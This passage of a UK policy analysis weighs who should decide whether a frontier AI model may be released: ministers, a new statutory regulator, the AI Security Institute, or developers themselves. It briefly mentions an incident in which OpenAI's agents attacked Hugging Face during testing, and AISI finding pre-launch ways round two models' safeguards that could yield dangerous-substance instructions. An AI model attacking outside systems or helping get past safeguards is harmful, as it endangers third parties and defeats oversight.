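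The government would have had to give operators as much notice as possible, so that they could challenge the decision in the High Court. In an emergency the notice might be only minutes, and the court would usually rule after the shutdown. A developer that only rented space in the data centre might have had to rely on ordinary judicial review.

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said the power would help if someone used British data centres to launch cyberattacks or developed superintelligent AI in Britain. Both examples involve a system that is already running or under development. The amendment would have done little about a model release, because a minister could not have used it to switch off a model that served British customers from American data centres, or to recall published weights.

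Ministers did not endorse the amendment and later rejected the idea. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, a legal commentary, argues that such a switch can work only if countries agree on when and how to use it. This is largely true of frontier models, most of which American and Chinese companies control, but it is too broad as a general claim, since Britain could stop an attack from a data centre in Wales by itself.

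### A separate regulator decides

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November, five weeks after its first hearing. At that hearing, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that led them to leave. Four developers then responded, and AISI appeared with senior officials on the last panel, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

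The committee says decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". AISI would supply technical evidence for those decisions, and a new statutory regulator would enforce them. The committee does not want AISI to become a regulator.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session that would let the regulator delay or prohibit a deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could adequately control. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the regulator could also pause high-risk training and testing, and require independent checks of a developer's safety claims. These powers would cover more than a release hold does, including accidents during testing like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

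Any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, which would avoid the Act's limit of one call-in per deal.

Favouritism is harder if ministers set the limit and the regulator decides individual cases. A minister who wanted to help one company would have to relax the rule for all of them, probably in public. But the regulator would still have a lot to decide. If ministers ruled that no model may give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the regulator would have to decide how much help is serious and whether the tests measured it properly. If ministers settled those questions in advance, their rules might be out of date within months.

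The committee does not expect a regulator to be enough. It recommends four measures alongside targeted regulation: a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention. It also wants the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

### AISI decides

On 16 June, four days after the US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a peer asked for AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models. The peer said that AISI had found ways round both models' safeguards before launch, including some that could have let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model "regardless".

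According to Hansard, the minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models but did not say whether it had found those flaws. She replied that sector regulators were best placed to know the risks in their fields. This reply hardly answers the question, because a model that helps someone make a poison does not belong to any one sector.

If the peer's account is right, a developer can launch a model despite a warning from AISI. The launch was not necessarily reckless, since Anthropic may have fixed the flaws first or judged that they revealed nothing users could not find elsewhere.

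One practical advantage of giving AISI the power is that the people who discovered a danger could act on it without first persuading another body. The main objection is that AISI depends on the companies it would be policing. The minister told the Lords that AISI gets early access because developers respect it. A developer might show AISI less if each weakness it found could stop a launch. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as already "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

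A legal right to see models would make AISI less dependent on developers' goodwill, but a company could still hand over a model and do nothing to help the testers understand it. The committee's separate regulator would not remove this problem either, since developers would know that AISI's findings might lead to a hold. The committee therefore wants to protect voluntary cooperation while also filling the gap in statutory access.

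If an AISI made the final decision, it would also be judging its own tests, and might miss a flaw that a separate regulator would notice.

Parliament could give AISI a statutory footing without a veto, for example through a right of access and a duty to report. The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a statutory footing, but the government did not commit to one in its November response.

### No new power for now

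In January 2025, the government agreed with a Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models (Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). In December 2025, a minister told MPs that AI law should balance growth and safety and remain adaptable (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Neither Keir Starmer's government nor Burnham's has introduced an AI bill.

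In its November response to the human rights committee, the government did not commit to a dedicated AI bill or a statutory oversight body. It said only that it would keep the existing framework under review, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

Ministers' public warnings have become much stronger, but AI minister Kanishka Narayan's October measures put no obligation on developers, as the Ada Lovelace Institute objected. On 30 November Burnham said AI was at a "tipping point" and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. His principles for an international agreement include independent checks on how developers manage risk, but he did not say what should happen if the experts and the developer disagree.

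Burnham hopes that leaders will sign the agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. No domestic power is due before the summit, although UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, citing Politico, reports that Burnham said it would be too late to wait until then to respond.

The best argument for his approach is that a British hold would bind few of the companies that matter, whereas an agreement that included the United States and China would bind nearly all of them. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee replied that ministers should pursue international agreement without delaying safeguards at home. Those safeguards could help the negotiations, because a country with a working system has something specific to offer. But there may be no agreement, and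 until there is a law or a treaty, each developer decides for itself when to launch.

### Growth and developers' own delays

Some people in the technology industry fear that heavy regulation would stifle innovation in Britain. *AI & Human Rights*, a law firm's commentary (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026), links this fear to the way companies keep updating their AI products without ever releasing a final version. A law that required approval for each product could therefore require it repeatedly.

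The committee argues that safeguards would help growth because businesses will not adopt technology they distrust. It calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. A peer made a similar argument in a debate on 4 June, calling past telecoms regulation "a key enabler" of British business (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That regulation is not closely comparable to a release hold, because much of it opened a former monopoly to competitors, while a hold keeps a product off the market.

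Neither side has shown how much harm a hold would do. The £400 billion figure is an upper estimate for AI as a whole and does not measure the value of getting a new model a few months earlier. Blair McDougall, then a minister responsible for small businesses, told MPs in July that firms' use of AI was often widespread but shallow, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). A firm that barely uses last year's model would lose little by waiting for the next one. A hold would mainly hurt start-ups that build products on the newest models, and cyber defenders whose opponents might already have those models.

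Some developers now ask for binding rules. OpenAI supports mandatory safety requirements for the largest AI companies, with independent assessment and rules on when development should slow or stop. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that a rich company can afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals. In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed testing, auditing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). OpenAI has also called for democratically accountable standards, which would fit the committee's plan for ministers to set the limits.

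Developers sometimes hold back models without being ordered to. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* reports that Anthropic recently delayed its next model to improve its safety and security. Supporters of the voluntary approach can fairly cite this as evidence that developers sometimes delay a release despite commercial pressure. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself when the model is ready. It also risks losing customers to a competitor that does not wait. A hold that applied to every developer would reduce that risk.

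### Ministers who also court AI investment

A minister deciding on model releases might also be asking the same companies to invest. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee in July that one of his first tasks was to negotiate for 100,000 advanced chips for Britain. He also said the government's AI growth zones, where data centres get faster planning decisions, had attracted more than £28 billion of private investment. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said many of the beneficiaries were American companies.

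The government's £500 million sovereign AI fund for British firms has invested in Ineffable Intelligence and Cosine. The minister in the Lords described these as investments "at the model level". If either company built a dangerous model, the government would be deciding whether to hold back a product in which it had a financial interest.

This does not show that a minister would let a dangerous model through. Ministers make similar choices under the Act, and they made LetterOne sell Upp despite its investment in British broadband. The risk is greater with AI because a few developers matter so much and will keep coming back with new models, whereas a minister who blocks a takeover may never deal with the buyer again.

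Since July, the same department has been responsible for business, trade and investment screening, so moving the decision to another minister there would not remove the conflict. A regulator would be further from the negotiations, but ministers would presumably appoint its leaders and set its budget, and they could weaken the limits it had to apply. AISI also depends on ministers for money, and Burnham now offers its expertise to companies as a service. Leaving the decision to developers would create a greater conflict, since they have the most to gain from a launch.

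One safeguard would be to publish AISI's findings with each decision, except for details that would help an attacker. A minister could still overrule the testers, but Parliament would know that it had happened.

### Pressure from the United States

Most of the models a British authority might want to hold back would be American. President Trump has dismissed international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), so his administration might well object if Britain delayed an American launch. Britain would struggle to resist. Narayan told MPs in July that Britain could not run AI without chips such as Nvidia's and would not be able to make them for years. At the same hearing, Byrne said the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in the preceding weeks.

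A minister would feel this pressure most, because the government also negotiates with Washington on trade and defence. But a minister could also bargain, perhaps by allowing a launch in return for earlier access to the next model. A regulator would have nothing to trade, but it could refuse more easily if the law required it to hold back any model that crossed the limit. Ministers could then tell Washington that the decision was not theirs, though the Americans might respond by pressing ministers to change the limit.

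AISI would be in the weakest position. The US government has interrupted testing by foreign institutes once, and it might do so again if AISI blocked an American product. Britain has no power to hold back a model, so it avoids this dispute but has to accept whatever the US government decides, as it did when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June.

The United States might also press Britain to block a Chinese model on thin evidence, and a minister might agree for the sake of the alliance. The Act offers some protection, because a minister cannot make a final order without finding that a risk to national security probably exists. A release law could require the same finding from whoever decides.

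### The skill to judge a model

AISI has the strongest claim to technical skill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it has recruited specialists into government on lower salaries than companies pay, and that AI safety organisations around the world use its testing tools. Its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press.

A new regulator would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, and might take some from AISI. If AISI supplied the evidence, the regulator would need fewer testers, but still enough to recognise weak evidence. Ludlam and colleagues doubt that one body could understand AI in every field, from healthcare to legal services. Their doubt concerns the human rights committee's proposal for a regulator covering all sectors, and applies less to a regulator that examines a few frontier models a year for a short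 list of severe dangers.

Ministers would nearly always need advice. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a Politico journalist who calls Narayan the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander". Burnham admitted to MPs that he had to be persuaded to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, though he was now very glad he had (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). A system that depended on one well-informed minister could fail if that minister were moved in the next reshuffle.

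Expertise may not settle the hardest cases. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A technical body can apply a limit that ministers have already set if every test shows that a model can design a dangerous virus. But if half the experts think the tests are misleading, someone has to choose between risking a disaster and imposing a delay that may be pointless. The argument for an elected decision-maker is strongest in such cases.

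### What the Investment Security Unit does for its minister

The Act also separates technical advice from the final decision, but differently from the committee's plan. The Investment Security Unit gathers evidence from specialists elsewhere in government and recommends a decision to the minister. The table compares this with the arrangements proposed for AI and those now in place.

| | Who sets the acceptable risk | Who supplies technical evidence | Who decides on a particular case |
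|---|---|---|---|
| The Act | The minister, mostly case by case | Specialists across government, through the Investment Security Unit | The minister |
| The committee's plan | Ministers, in advance | AISI | A new regulator |
| The peer's request | Parliament or AISI, depending on the law | AISI | AISI |
| The present position | Each developer | The developer, and AISI if the developer agrees | The developer |

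AISI is more like the National Cyber Security Centre, which gave technical advice on Upp, than the Investment Security Unit. It tests models, but it does not process applications, work to statutory deadlines or draft legal orders. A minister with a power over releases would therefore need a second team to run the cases. The Investment Security Unit already does this kind of work, but it would probably need more staff first because its queue of notifications is growing.

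The unit's advice does not bind the minister, and other departments can disagree with it, as the Treasury did over FTDI. The public learned of that disagreement only because the company sued. Under the committee's plan, a minister could not replace the regulator's decision on a model unless the law allowed an appeal to ministers.

Dividing the work also makes it harder to say when an authority knows about a model. In FTDI's case, the High Court treated the unit's knowledge as the minister's. AISI may see an early version of a model long before its launch. If AISI's knowledge likewise counted as the regulator's, a time limit could start, or even expire, before the regulator knew about the model. A release law could avoid this by starting the time limit only when the developer formally notifies the body that will decide.
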